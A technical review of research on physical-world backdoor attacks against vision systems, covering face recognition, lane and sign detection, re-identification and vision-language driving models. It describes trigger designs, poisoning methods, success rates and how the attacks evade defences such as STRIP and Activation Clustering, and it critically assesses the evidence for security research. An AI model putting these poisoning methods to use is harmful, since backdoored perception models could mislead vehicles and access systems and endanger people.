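A face-recognition system usually crops the face before resizing it, so a sticker used as the trigger keeps its size relative to the face. Distance then makes the sticker less sharp instead of smaller in the resized image. Cropping and aligning can also move the sticker by a few pixels.

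Lighting changes the trigger's brightness and can put part of it in shadow. Blur from poor focus or movement mixes neighbouring pixels and destroys fine patterns first. Hair or a hand may cover part of the trigger. The camera or its software may also compress the picture, which removes small details.

### What carries over from adversarial examples

Much of this account comes from research on adversarial examples, in which people had already printed patterns, photographed them and found that they stopped working. The optics are the same for a backdoor trigger, but the attacker can compensate in different ways.

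Write $h$ for a random distortion, such as a rotation or dimmer light, and $T_r(x_0)$ for an image with the pattern $r$ added. An attacker making an adversarial example can't change the model, so she looks for a pattern that works on average across the distortions:

$$\min_{r}\; \operatorname{avg}_{x_0,h}\, L\big(f_{w_0}(h(T_r(x_0))),\, t\big)$$

A backdoor attacker can keep the pattern fixed and make the model tolerate the distortions instead:

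$$\min_{w_\varepsilon}\; \operatorname{avg}_{x_0}\, L\big(f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_0),\, y_0\big) + \operatorname{avg}_{x_0,h}\, L\big(f_{w_\varepsilon}(h(T(x_0))),\, t\big)$$

A backdoor attacker has an advantage because she can choose an ordinary object that a camera captures reliably, and doesn't need precise colours that a printer might get wrong. But the network may learn the trigger too narrowly, so that a small shift stops it working, or too broadly, so that similar objects activate the backdoor. Findings about printed adversarial patterns therefore help explain how a camera changes a trigger, but they can't be used to predict a backdoor's success rate.

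### Moving a trigger by two or three pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) give the clearest measurement of a trigger learned too narrowly in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. (Yiming Li is the first author of both this study and *Backdoor Learning*.) They used BadNets to train CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey trigger in the bottom right corner. The attack success rate was 100% with the trigger in its usual place, but fell below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels in the test images.

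CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so this shift is 6% to 9% of the width. A person wearing a sticker could easily move it that far by turning her head.

They also changed the brightness of the grey pixels, which had a value of 128 in training. The success rate dropped sharply when the pixels were darker but changed little when they were brighter. Dim lighting might therefore weaken this trigger more than bright lighting, though they tested only one pattern.

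Next they flipped whole test images left to right, or shrank them by a few pixels and put a black border around them at random. They proposed these changes as a defence, but the results also show what happens when an attacker prepares for distortion. In the "+" versions of the attacks, each poisoned image went through similar random changes every time the network trained on it. These are the attack success rates for the VGG-19 classifier:

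| Attack | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| BadNets+ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended picture+ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label attack | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label attack+ | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

Flipping did nothing to the clean-label attack because its trigger is symmetrical.

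The "+" results are a best case for the attacker because the attacker trained on the same kinds of change that the test used. Another possible reason for these results is that the network learned to associate the black border itself with the target label, since Li, Zhai and colleagues changed only the poisoned images during training. The clean-label attack+ did better on images with a border than on unchanged ones, which fits this explanation.

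Despite its title, the paper includes only a very small camera test. The researchers printed some CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The improved attack, BadNets+, worked on all the photographs shown, while BadNets failed, but the researchers don't report how many pictures they tested or the success rate. The study is good evidence that a fixed trigger can be fragile, but weak evidence of how often BadNets+ works through a camera.

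### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used photographs of real objects for both training and testing. They recruited ten volunteers and chose seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo outline, a filled-in temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors, 535 without an object and 2,670 with one.

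For each attack, they gave photographs of people wearing one object the name of a single target person. They added these to the ordinary photographs and fine-tuned a network that already recognised faces. In the main results, a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned, which works out at about 140 pictures. They repeated each attack with all ten people as the target and averaged the success rates:

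| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Networks with no backdoor scored 10%, so these rates appear to include photographs of the target person. The researchers call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. That is fair for VGG16 with the six successful objects, but less so for DenseNet, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 90–94% with five of those objects.

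Wenger and colleagues think the earrings failed as triggers because of where people wear them. Size is an unlikely cause, because the tattoos were about the same size and worked well. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. When the researchers edited the images to put the earrings in the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving other triggers down to the neck lowered their success rates, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

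On DenseNet, though, sunglasses at the neck still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 95%, but clean accuracy was only 82% and 64%, respectively. In these tests, networks with off-face triggers often gave the target's name to people wearing nothing unusual. A high success rate can therefore result from the network overusing the target label rather than detecting the object.

**Image quality.** The attacks mostly still worked on images with blur, compression or noise. Those using sunglasses or the bandana kept high success rates even when ordinary accuracy fell visibly, but for some smaller objects both fell. The researchers added these defects with software, so this part of the study doesn't test a real camera that is out of focus. They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place with a different phone, and the attack succeeded on about 95% of the faces taken from the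 videos.

An attacker would find it hard to photograph everyone in a dataset wearing the same bandana. In a further test on VGG16, the researchers mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only photographs of the volunteers. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. When the researchers trained networks on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in digitally, real sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as the pasted ones.

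A small trial on everyday objects, such as mugs and backpacks, used a yellow smiley sticker and reached about 90% success. This result is less convincing because all the ordinary pictures came from ImageNet, while all the ones with the sticker were taken in the researchers' own surroundings. The network may have learned to recognise those surroundings instead of the sticker.

The learned trigger was often too broad, so other accessories could set off the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. An owner would probably notice that the model kept identifying people in hats as the same employee.

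The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever set it off, apparently because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs and the network learned to tell glasses apart. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. A physical trigger's precision can therefore depend on what other people in the dataset are wearing. An attacker can also make the trigger more precise by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects, which reduced the bandana's accidental activations but didn't eliminate them.

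The researchers tried four defences that others had tested only on digital triggers. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small change that makes it give any image the same label. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for training images that produce unusual activity inside the network. STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant.

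| Object | Neural Cleanse: models flagged | Spectral Signatures: poisoned images found | Activation Clustering: poisoned images found | STRIP: triggered images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

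Spectral Signatures found 40% of the poisoned images, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. The researchers' explanation is that a face with a bandana produces much the same activity in the network as a face without one, whereas a block of random pixels stands out. STRIP has a different problem, because it blends two photographs together and this makes real objects fade.

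### Training the model to expect distortion

The photographs in that study were mostly well-lit and taken from straight ahead. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) criticise the study for this and for using test photographs that closely resemble the training ones. They say physical adversarial examples inspired their own method, physical transformations for backdoors (PTB), which follows the second formula above.

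Each time the network trains on a poisoned image, PTB has a 50% chance of changing the image first. When it does, it resizes the image to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original size, tilts it sideways or up and down, rotates it, alters its brightness and adds noise. These changes don't include covering part of the trigger.

Xue and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on 10,000 images of 100 people. An attacker then wore a 6 cm black square, a black triangle or black-framed glasses, and they photographed her with a real camera. A "simple" scene had ideal conditions and a "complex" one had difficult ones. For each kind of scene they used 20 photographs and repeated the attack with five different target people. The average success rates were:

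| Trigger | Simple scene, no PTB | Simple scene, PTB | Complex scene, no PTB | Complex scene, PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

Without PTB, the results in simple scenes agree well with those of Wenger and colleagues. In complex scenes, the same square's success rate fell from 91% to 5%, which shows how misleading a frontal photograph can be. In *PTB*, the 2022 journal version, Xue, He and colleagues report a similar gap on a second set of faces, with success rates of 78% to 86% using the method and 13% to 21% without it.

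The gap may be smaller in practice. Many developers rotate and shift their training images to improve accuracy, as Wenger and colleagues did, and this would also expose the network to some distorted triggers. The comparison network in the table was trained on poisoned images without these distortions. Xue and colleagues also group all the difficult conditions together, so their results don't show whether angle, distance or lighting reduced the attack's success the most.

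A more serious problem is that PTB distorts only the poisoned images. The network could therefore learn, at least in part, that a tilted or noisy face means the target person, with or without the sticker. Networks can learn this kind of association. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) deliberately uses a particular rotation or shift as the trigger, and reports that it works in both digital and physical tests. Xue and colleagues don't report any photographs of the attacker at the same angles without the sticker, which would show how much of PTB's success comes from the sticker.

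The method is described as data poisoning, but it also requires control of the training, because it makes new distortions in every round. A data supplier could only hand over a fixed set of already distorted images. The high PTB figures are therefore relevant to assessing the threat from a dishonest training service, not from the owner of a few websites.

### Finding trigger photographs in existing datasets

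Taking thousands of photographs is slow, which partly explains why there are so few physical studies. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) instead looked for suitable photographs in ImageNet and Open Images. If many pictures of guitars, umbrellas and skateboards also contain jeans, a researcher can relabel those pictures and use jeans as the trigger.

One method for choosing a trigger treats a dataset as a network of objects, linking objects that appear in the same pictures. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. From those objects, the method selects ones that rarely appear with each other, because a picture containing both a guitar and an umbrella could confuse the classifier for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

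Classifiers trained on Open Images data, a fifth of it poisoned, gave the target label to 68% of pictures with the trigger. Their accuracy on clean pictures was 72%, compared with 79% for classifiers without a backdoor. When the researchers skipped the step that separates overlapping objects, the attack worked on 63% of pictures with the trigger and clean accuracy was 58%.

These tests used existing photographs in which the objects were really present rather than pasted in, but the researchers didn't place a trigger in front of a camera themselves. The 68% result shows that a network can learn a varied, everyday object as a trigger, but not how often an attacker could make the backdoor work at a chosen place and time.

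The same four defences also did poorly here. Spectral Signatures flagged 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing the flagged pictures and retraining cut the trigger's success by only 4% on average.

### Generating pictures of the object

In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of the trigger object instead of looking for them, then tested the backdoor on real objects. In their attack, known as VSSC, a language model suggests objects that would look natural in the dataset, such as a red flower beside a dog. An image-editing model adds the object to some training pictures, and a vision-language model checks that the object is there and looks plausible.

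The editor draws a somewhat different flower each time, in lighting that suits the picture. The hope is that the classifier will learn flowers in general and respond to a real one. The researchers tested this in three ways, here with a ResNet-18 classifier and a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Test images | Red flower, dog breeds | Nuts, types of food |
|---|---|---|
| Edited image files | 95.7% | 93.9% |
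| Edited images, printed and photographed | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Photographs of real objects | 65.0% | 60.0% |

Printing the pictures and photographing the prints had almost no effect on the success rate, but switching to real objects cut it by about a third. A printed picture still contains a flower that the image editor drew, much like the ones in training. If a paper's "physical" test uses only photographed prints, its results may therefore greatly overestimate how well a real object would work.

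Older triggers did poorly in the print test. BadNets' success rate fell from 99.6% on image files to 0% on printed dog pictures, and the input-aware attack also fell to 0%. WaNet appeared to do better, at 76.2%, but its classifier recognised only a third of the ordinary printed dogs. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, so small differences between attacks mean little.

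The physical test of VSSC used 100 photographs of real objects per trigger. Across two classifiers and four objects, the attack's success rate was 59% to 68% when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and 81% to 100% when 30% was. As Wu and colleagues' survey says, VSSC achieves a physical attack by editing images digitally. But an attacker who can poison only 5% of the data should expect it to fail about a third of the time.

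This loss seems to conflict with the earlier finding that pasted sunglasses train a network about as well as real ones. The results probably differ because Wenger and colleagues pasted in a photograph of the same sunglasses that people later wore. Their classifier was therefore trained on that exact object, whereas VSSC's classifier had to recognise a new flower.

### Physical triggers with correct labels

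In all of these physical tests, the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned images, so a person checking the dataset might notice a photo of a stranger in sunglasses labelled with the chief executive's name. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They slightly altered ordinary pictures of the target person, without adding the attacker or the sunglasses, and kept that person's name on them.

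Their most effective method, gradient matching, works on the same principle as the batch-order attack described under training, except that the attacker alters the target's pictures instead of searching for suitable ones. She needs photographs of herself wearing the sunglasses to compute the changes, and in these tests she also knew the network's design.

The tests used real photographs of people wearing real sunglasses. When the attacker changed colour values by up to 16, on a scale of 0 to 255, in 5% of the target's pictures, the attack succeeded 85.0% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the pair of attacker and target. Halving the size of the changes lowered the rate to 23% or less for four of the five pairs, including one where it fell to zero. Making the changes harder to see therefore makes the backdoor less reliable.

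The fifth pair was unusual because even a network trained without poisoned images mistook the attacker for the target 26.2% of the time when the attacker wore sunglasses. Dao, Le and colleagues think this happened because the target wore similar-looking glasses in some training photographs. An attacker could choose a target by looking for such a resemblance.

The attack did much worse on animals. The researchers photographed cats with a tennis ball and tried to make a classifier mistake them for a fox, a kangaroo or one of three other animals. With the larger changes, the success rate was only 5.3% to 13.4% when they altered 5% of the pictures of the target animal, and 10.3% to 36.3% when they altered 10%. The researchers suggest that sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes and nose, which a face-recognition network relies on, whereas a tennis ball leaves most of the cat in view.

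## Physical attacks on detectors, vehicles and robots

In most of the physical tests described so far, a classifier had to name a face, a flower or an animal in a single photograph. A car or robot has to find objects anywhere in a moving scene and act on what it finds. Papers about attacks on these systems often claim success "in the physical world", which can mean anything from a photograph of a printed picture to a vehicle driving off the road. Their success rates can't be compared without knowing how each attack was tested.

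### Ordering the tests by realism

The table lists five kinds of test, from least to most realistic. The order is this report's own, not one taken from the surveys.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edited image files | Evidence that the model has learned the trigger | The real object and the camera |
| Prints, photographed again | A printer and a camera | Depth, and views from other sides |
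| Real objects in still scenes | The object itself, in real light | Movement |
| Video with movement | Changing distance, angle and blur | The effect of the system's own actions |
| A complete system | Actions that change what the camera sees next | Whatever conditions the researchers didn't try |

Moving from photographed prints to real objects can change the result a lot. With the VSSC attack, photographing prints made almost no difference to the success rate, but using real objects cut it by about a third. In *DiffPhysBA*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier version of the VSSC paper for testing only prints, which can't show how an object looks from several sides.

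You can't tell from the trigger alone whether researchers tested a physical attack. Abbasi and colleagues list T-shirts, cargo bags and exercise balls among the triggers used against object detectors, but a researcher can paste a picture of an exercise ball into an image file as easily as a coloured square.

A more realistic test isn't always better evidence. A hundred careful photographs may give a better estimate of how often an attack works than one drive with a real car. Simulators are hard to rank by realism because a simulated car's steering changes the images it receives next, as in a real drive, but no real camera is involved.

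### Five studies compared

Two of the main studies attack lane detection, which finds the edges of the lane for a driving system. Both *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) use traffic cones as the trigger. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses traffic signs painted with ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. Sun and colleagues use a purple shoulder bag to fool systems that recognise the same person across several cameras. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a person holding an umbrella to attack object detectors.

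The table gives each study's most realistic test. A dash means that the main account of the physical tests doesn't report how often the backdoor responds without the trigger (false activations).

| Study | Intended error | Most realistic test | Conditions | Success rate | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane seems to bend the wrong way | Complete system: two vehicles, two sites | Several distances from the cones | Examples only | – |
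| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Lane lines in the wrong place | Still scenes: 100 images, four closed-road sites | Day and night | 57% | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Sign missed, invented or misread | Still scenes: 104 photographs | 5 m away, moderate light | 94.2–100% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Wearer matched to someone else | Still scenes: 2,478 images of 141 people, with and without the bag | Indoors and outdoors | 69.4–94.4% | – |
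| Zhao and colleagues | Person missed, or read as a stop sign | Video: nine clips | 1–17 m, all angles, indoor light to strong sun | 91.9–100% | 0–11.0% of frames |

The success rates measure different things, so the table can't show which attack is the most dangerous. The lowest rate, 57%, comes from a task where a single mistake could put a car in the wrong lane.

### Traffic cones and lane detection

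Han and colleagues assume that a dishonest data supplier or labelling company alters part of the training set. Their trigger is two cones close together near the lane boundary, one upright and one fallen over. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so they expected few accidental activations. But a fallen cone beside an upright one isn't unusual at roadworks, and their main results don't include similar arrangements, such as two upright cones.

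They added the cones digitally to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew one lane boundary in the wrong direction. A lane detector outputs lines instead of a label, so they measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. On 50 edited test images, the average error ranged from 18.5° to 25.7° across four kinds of network. Networks without a backdoor were off by at most 3.1° on images with the cones, so the cones alone don't explain the errors.

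A car that travelled 10 metres in a direction 24° off course would end up about 4 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a typical lane. But 24° is an average, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. It could come from similar errors on every image or from very large errors on half of them.

A second version of the attack hides the cones from anyone who inspects the training images. Training software usually shrinks images first, and an attacker can prepare a picture that looks quite different once shrunk. The full-size picture shows a right-hand bend with correct lane labels. The shrunken one shows a left-hand bend with two cones but keeps the labels for the right-hand bend. The average error on edited test images was 21.3° to 34.9°. The attacker has to know which shrinking method the developer uses, or supply pictures for each common method.

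Han and colleagues then put real cones on the ground and tested a small unmanned vehicle and a Baidu Apollo car in a parking area and on a road. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. This is the most realistic result in the table, because the vehicle steered itself and its camera's view changed as it turned. It shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but Han and colleagues don't say how many runs they made or how many failed. They measured their success rate of about 96% on the public dataset, not on the vehicles.

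The 57% in the later cone study is a more useful estimate of reliability. The researchers trained the network on edited pictures only, then photographed two types of real cone. When they used software to add rain, blur and partial cover to the photographs, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. A fall from 57% to 45% means that about a fifth of the successful attacks stopped working, though the researchers call these drops slight.

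Attackers can also make the trigger less specific. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used shapeless patches that resemble mud, so that dirt of many shapes on the road or the lens can activate the backdoor from different viewpoints. They report an average success rate about 25% better than earlier attacks. This flexibility could also make the backdoor hard to control, since ordinary mud might activate it without the attacker's involvement.

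### Why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers

In the face-recognition experiments, sunglasses digitally pasted into training photographs worked about as well as real ones. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, found that this kind of poisoning works on classifiers but doesn't produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) cites the same finding as a weakness of earlier attacks that used artificial triggers. One likely reason is that a face-recognition system crops and resizes each face, whereas a detector has to recognize a sign that may be tiny in one frame and large a second later.

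Doan and colleagues developed a poisoning method called MORPHING to overcome this, and released videos of the results. In the videos, detectors misclassify eight kinds of traffic sign, including stop and give-way signs, as 110 km/h speed limits, and cars as motorcycles. The test video website, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, also shows signs disappearing from the detector's output. The videos are good evidence that such attacks can work on a moving scene, but a reader can't get a success rate from them without knowing how the researchers chose the clips.

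Newer attacks try to include real viewing conditions in training. *DETOUR* (2026) requires a practical trigger to be printable and to work anywhere in the picture, at different sizes and fields of view. Its researchers trained on many views of a real mug. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) aim to overload or blind the whole detector instead of changing its answer about one object. Zhao and colleagues report that Zhang's team used an image generator to produce the trigger under varied conditions.

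### Fluorescent signs and vision-language driving models

To make a trigger that the attacker can switch on and off, Yuan and colleagues drew a heart on a traffic sign in ink that is transparent until ultraviolet light turns it red. The attacker trains a model to respond to the red heart, publishes the model, and then waits with an ultraviolet lamp near a sign painted with the heart. The training images combine photographs of the glowing heart with computer-generated versions that fill the gaps between them, covering different distances and light levels.

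The success rates of 94.2% to 100% all come from photographs taken in a favourable set-up, with a 60 cm sign and with the camera and a 120-watt lamp both 5 metres away. Success fell to between 83.7% and 90.4% in brighter light, at 3,000 lux, and fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. In a "sunny" test, the attack succeeded more often than at 3,000 lux on all three models tested under both conditions. Direct sunlight is usually far brighter than 3,000 lux, so the sunny photographs probably don't show the sign in full midday sun.

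Yuan and colleagues argue that the 20-metre limit doesn't reduce the danger because cars make driving decisions only once they are close. That depends on the decision. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 32 metres to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 32 \text{ m}$$

The car should therefore have recognised a stop sign from well over 20 metres away. If the detector loses the sign only after that, a car that stores earlier detections could still stop. The 20-metre limit matters less when the attacker wants the car to detect a stop sign that isn't there, because sudden braking at that distance could still cause a rear-end collision.

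They also tested two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, by asking what the sign was and what the vehicle should do. The lowest success rate for these models was 94.2%, compared with 96.2% for the two ordinary detectors, so the vision-language models were about as vulnerable.

The answers about what the vehicle should do are harder to interpret. When the original LLaVA-1.5 was shown a sign with a speed limit of 30 and no trigger, it output that the vehicle should stop completely before the zone. If the attacker's chosen answer is "stop", a fair test has to subtract the times the model produces that answer without a trigger.

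Yuan and colleagues list an earlier physical attack by Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) on a vision-language driving model, with a football or a balloon as the trigger. They point out that such an object affects every passing vehicle that runs the backdoored model, and that the attacker has to come back to remove it. Footballs and balloons also appear near roads without an attacker placing them, so a false-activation rate would be especially useful for this attack.

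Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the AI component and not a whole vehicle, so the photographs and the models' answers don't show what a car would do.

### Umbrellas, clothes and bags

Zhao and colleagues used the relative position of two objects as the trigger. Their backdoor activates when the boxes around a person and an umbrella overlap in a certain way, as they do when someone holds the umbrella overhead. A dishonest labelling company could plant it without altering any images. They found 1,779 suitable images among 118,287 in a public dataset, a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and either relabelled the people as stop signs or deleted their labels.

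The trigger depends on the arrangement of the objects rather than on a colour or pattern, which may explain why it worked so well in different light and at different angles. But street cameras see people under umbrellas whenever it rains, so the attacker would have little control over when the backdoor activated. An owner who tested the detector on a wet day might well notice that it kept missing pedestrians.

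This study measures false activations in frames where the umbrella was in the wrong position. The highest rate reported in the text is 3.92%, but that is an average over three videos. In one of them, a detector wrongly responded in 10.99% of such frames, or about 90 of 817. Most false activations occurred when the umbrella was almost in the trigger position.

Other researchers have used clothes in their attacks. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) describes about 11,800 images and video frames in which T-shirts and hats make the detector's box around a person vanish. Zhao and colleagues note that an earlier T-shirt attack worked only up to about 10 metres, and that its creators added training pictures from situations where the attack had performed poorly. This is a sensible way to improve an attack, but testing it in similar situations will then overstate how well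 it works elsewhere.

Triggers needn't be visible to an ordinary camera. Yin (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used temperature as a trigger for thermal-camera detectors and reports success rates of up to 98.38% at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot. That figure is the best result, so it doesn't show how well a typical attempt would work. *Phantom*, another attack triggered by how objects interact, is harder still to assess because its abstract gives no figures and states only that the attack "remains effective" in physical environments.

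Sun and colleagues' purple-bag study gives the clearest comparison between edited and real images. Their target is person re-identification, in which a system takes a picture of someone and ranks stored pictures by how similar they look. They used an image generator to add purple bags to a fifth of the training data, then photographed volunteers with a real bag. For six models trained on one dataset, the success rates were:

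| Model | Edited images | Real bag |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| ConvNext | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| BoT | 96.5% | 84.1% |
| HRNet-18 | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| AGW | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| PCB | 95.8% | 69.4% |

The six models are only about one point apart on edited images but 25 points apart with a real bag. A high score on edited images is therefore a poor predictor of which model an attacker could fool in front of a camera.

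The abstract claims a success rate above 90% in both settings, but only two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset reached that with the real bag. The test is also fairly lenient, because it counts an attack as successful if the target person appears anywhere in the first ten results. The models without a backdoor put the right person in the first ten only 15% to 61% of the time in the physical test. Someone who only wanted to avoid recognition would often have succeeded without a backdoor, so the results are better evidence for impersonation than for evasion.

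### What 45 successes in 50 photographs can show

Suppose an attack works in 45 out of 50 photographs. The measured success rate is 90%, but another 50 photographs would probably give a slightly different figure. A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit such a result. With measured rate $\hat p$, $n$ photographs and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

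For $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, this gives about 79% to 96%. A second attack that worked in 42 of 50 photographs might therefore be just as good.

The same caution applies to false activations. If a backdoor never activates in 50 photographs without the trigger, the confidence interval for its false-activation rate still runs from 0% to about 7%.

The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Photographs from the same place usually aren't, because they share the same light, background and object. A rough correction replaces $n$ with

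$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of photographs per scene and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 50 photographs come from five scenes with ten each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth only about nine independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 58% to 98%.

Video makes this problem worse, because extra frames from the same clip provide almost no evidence about whether an attack would work on a different street or day. Ten seconds at 60 frames a second gives 600 frames, and 540 successes would seem to narrow the interval to between 87% and 92%. The number of scenes, people and objects is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of frames. Zhao and colleagues' 17,100 frames amount to less than five minutes of video, and their three clips with varying umbrella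 positions involve only two people and two umbrellas.

The 57% result with traffic cones has an interval of about 47% to 66% if all 100 images are treated as independent. They come from only four sites, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

A car usually relies on more than one frame before it acts. Its software may track an object over several frames and ignore an answer that appears only briefly. Suppose a car accepts a sign only if it appears in at least three of the last five frames. If each frame has an independent 30% chance of being wrong in the same way, the car accepts the false sign only about 16% of the time. If the chance is 95%, it accepts the false sign almost every time.

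Errors in real video tend to come in runs, however, because the angle and light change gradually. Suppose the detector is wrong in 30% of the frames during a ten-second approach. Scattered errors would mostly fail the three-of-five test, but three seconds of continuous errors would easily pass it. A paper that reports only the percentage of wrong frames omits how the errors are grouped, which matters most for how the car behaves.

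*ShapeShifter* (2018) shows how much a detector's output can vary in one drive. It used adversarial examples instead of a backdoor, but the same question about tracking applies. As a car approached an altered stop sign, the detector reported a sports ball in 160 frames, an apple and a sports ball in one, and nothing in the other 284. Tracking objects across frames might have filtered out the ball, but the detector never reported a stop sign to track, so the car would have needed another cue to stop.

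Tracking can also make an error last longer. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li and colleagues describe an attack that causes long-term tracking failures by altering only a few frames.

Other sensors and stored information help with some camera errors more than others. Radar can detect a car that the camera has mistaken for a motorcycle, and it may still detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, but it can't read a speed limit sign. A map might contain the correct limit, but not a temporary sign that workers put up that morning. The protection also depends on which source the software follows when they conflict.

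A vehicle makes repeated decisions, so it has a chance to correct itself. If it starts to turn the wrong way, the cones may leave the camera's view, and the vehicle may then recognise the lane again and steer back. But it may already be too close to the trees, as Han and colleagues' vehicle apparently was. The outcome depends on speed, steering and the space available, so only a test of the complete system can show which happens.

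In some systems, a single wrong output can cause harm that later correct outputs can't undo. If a door opens as soon as a camera recognises an employee, one misidentification can let an attacker in. If a car brakes hard because of one wrong output, a car close behind may hit it.

### Robots and the embodied-AI survey

*Safety in Embodied AI*, from May 2026, reviews more than 500 papers on machines that sense and act in the physical world. Li and colleagues group the risks by capability: perception, reasoning, planning, action and interaction with people, and work as an agent with memory and tools. They list backdoors under perception, planning, and action and interaction. This grouping is useful for robots because a trigger can affect the plan or the movement even if the robot identifies every object correctly.

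They say that perception errors "propagate and amplify" through the rest of the system, so that a misclassified object leads to unsafe plans and dangerous actions. The warning is reasonable, but tracking and extra sensors can stop an error before it affects how the vehicle or robot moves. The "Real-world Danger" column in their summary table lists possible consequences, such as loss of control, rather than incidents that have happened.

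The survey's "physical" label also isn't evidence that an attack was tested with a real camera. Its table of adversarial attacks on vision labels 14 as physical, but gives "real-world data" as the dataset for only four of them. For four others, it lists only a simulator or game engine. The dataset column may leave out some road tests, so it doesn't prove that the remaining attacks were never tried outdoors.

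An attack on a robot policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements, needs a different measure of success. A robot may process hundreds of images in one attempt to pick up a cup, and a wrong movement early on changes all the images that follow, so the whole attempt counts as one trial. A convincing test would repeat the task from the beginning many times, with and without the trigger, and count how often the robot did what the attacker wanted. AnyDoor's robot example doesn't meet this standard because its measurements come from edited images.

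### Attacks outside research

None of the studies in this section documents a backdoor attack on a vehicle, robot or camera system outside research. In their physical tests, researchers attacked models they had backdoored themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise stated in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models.

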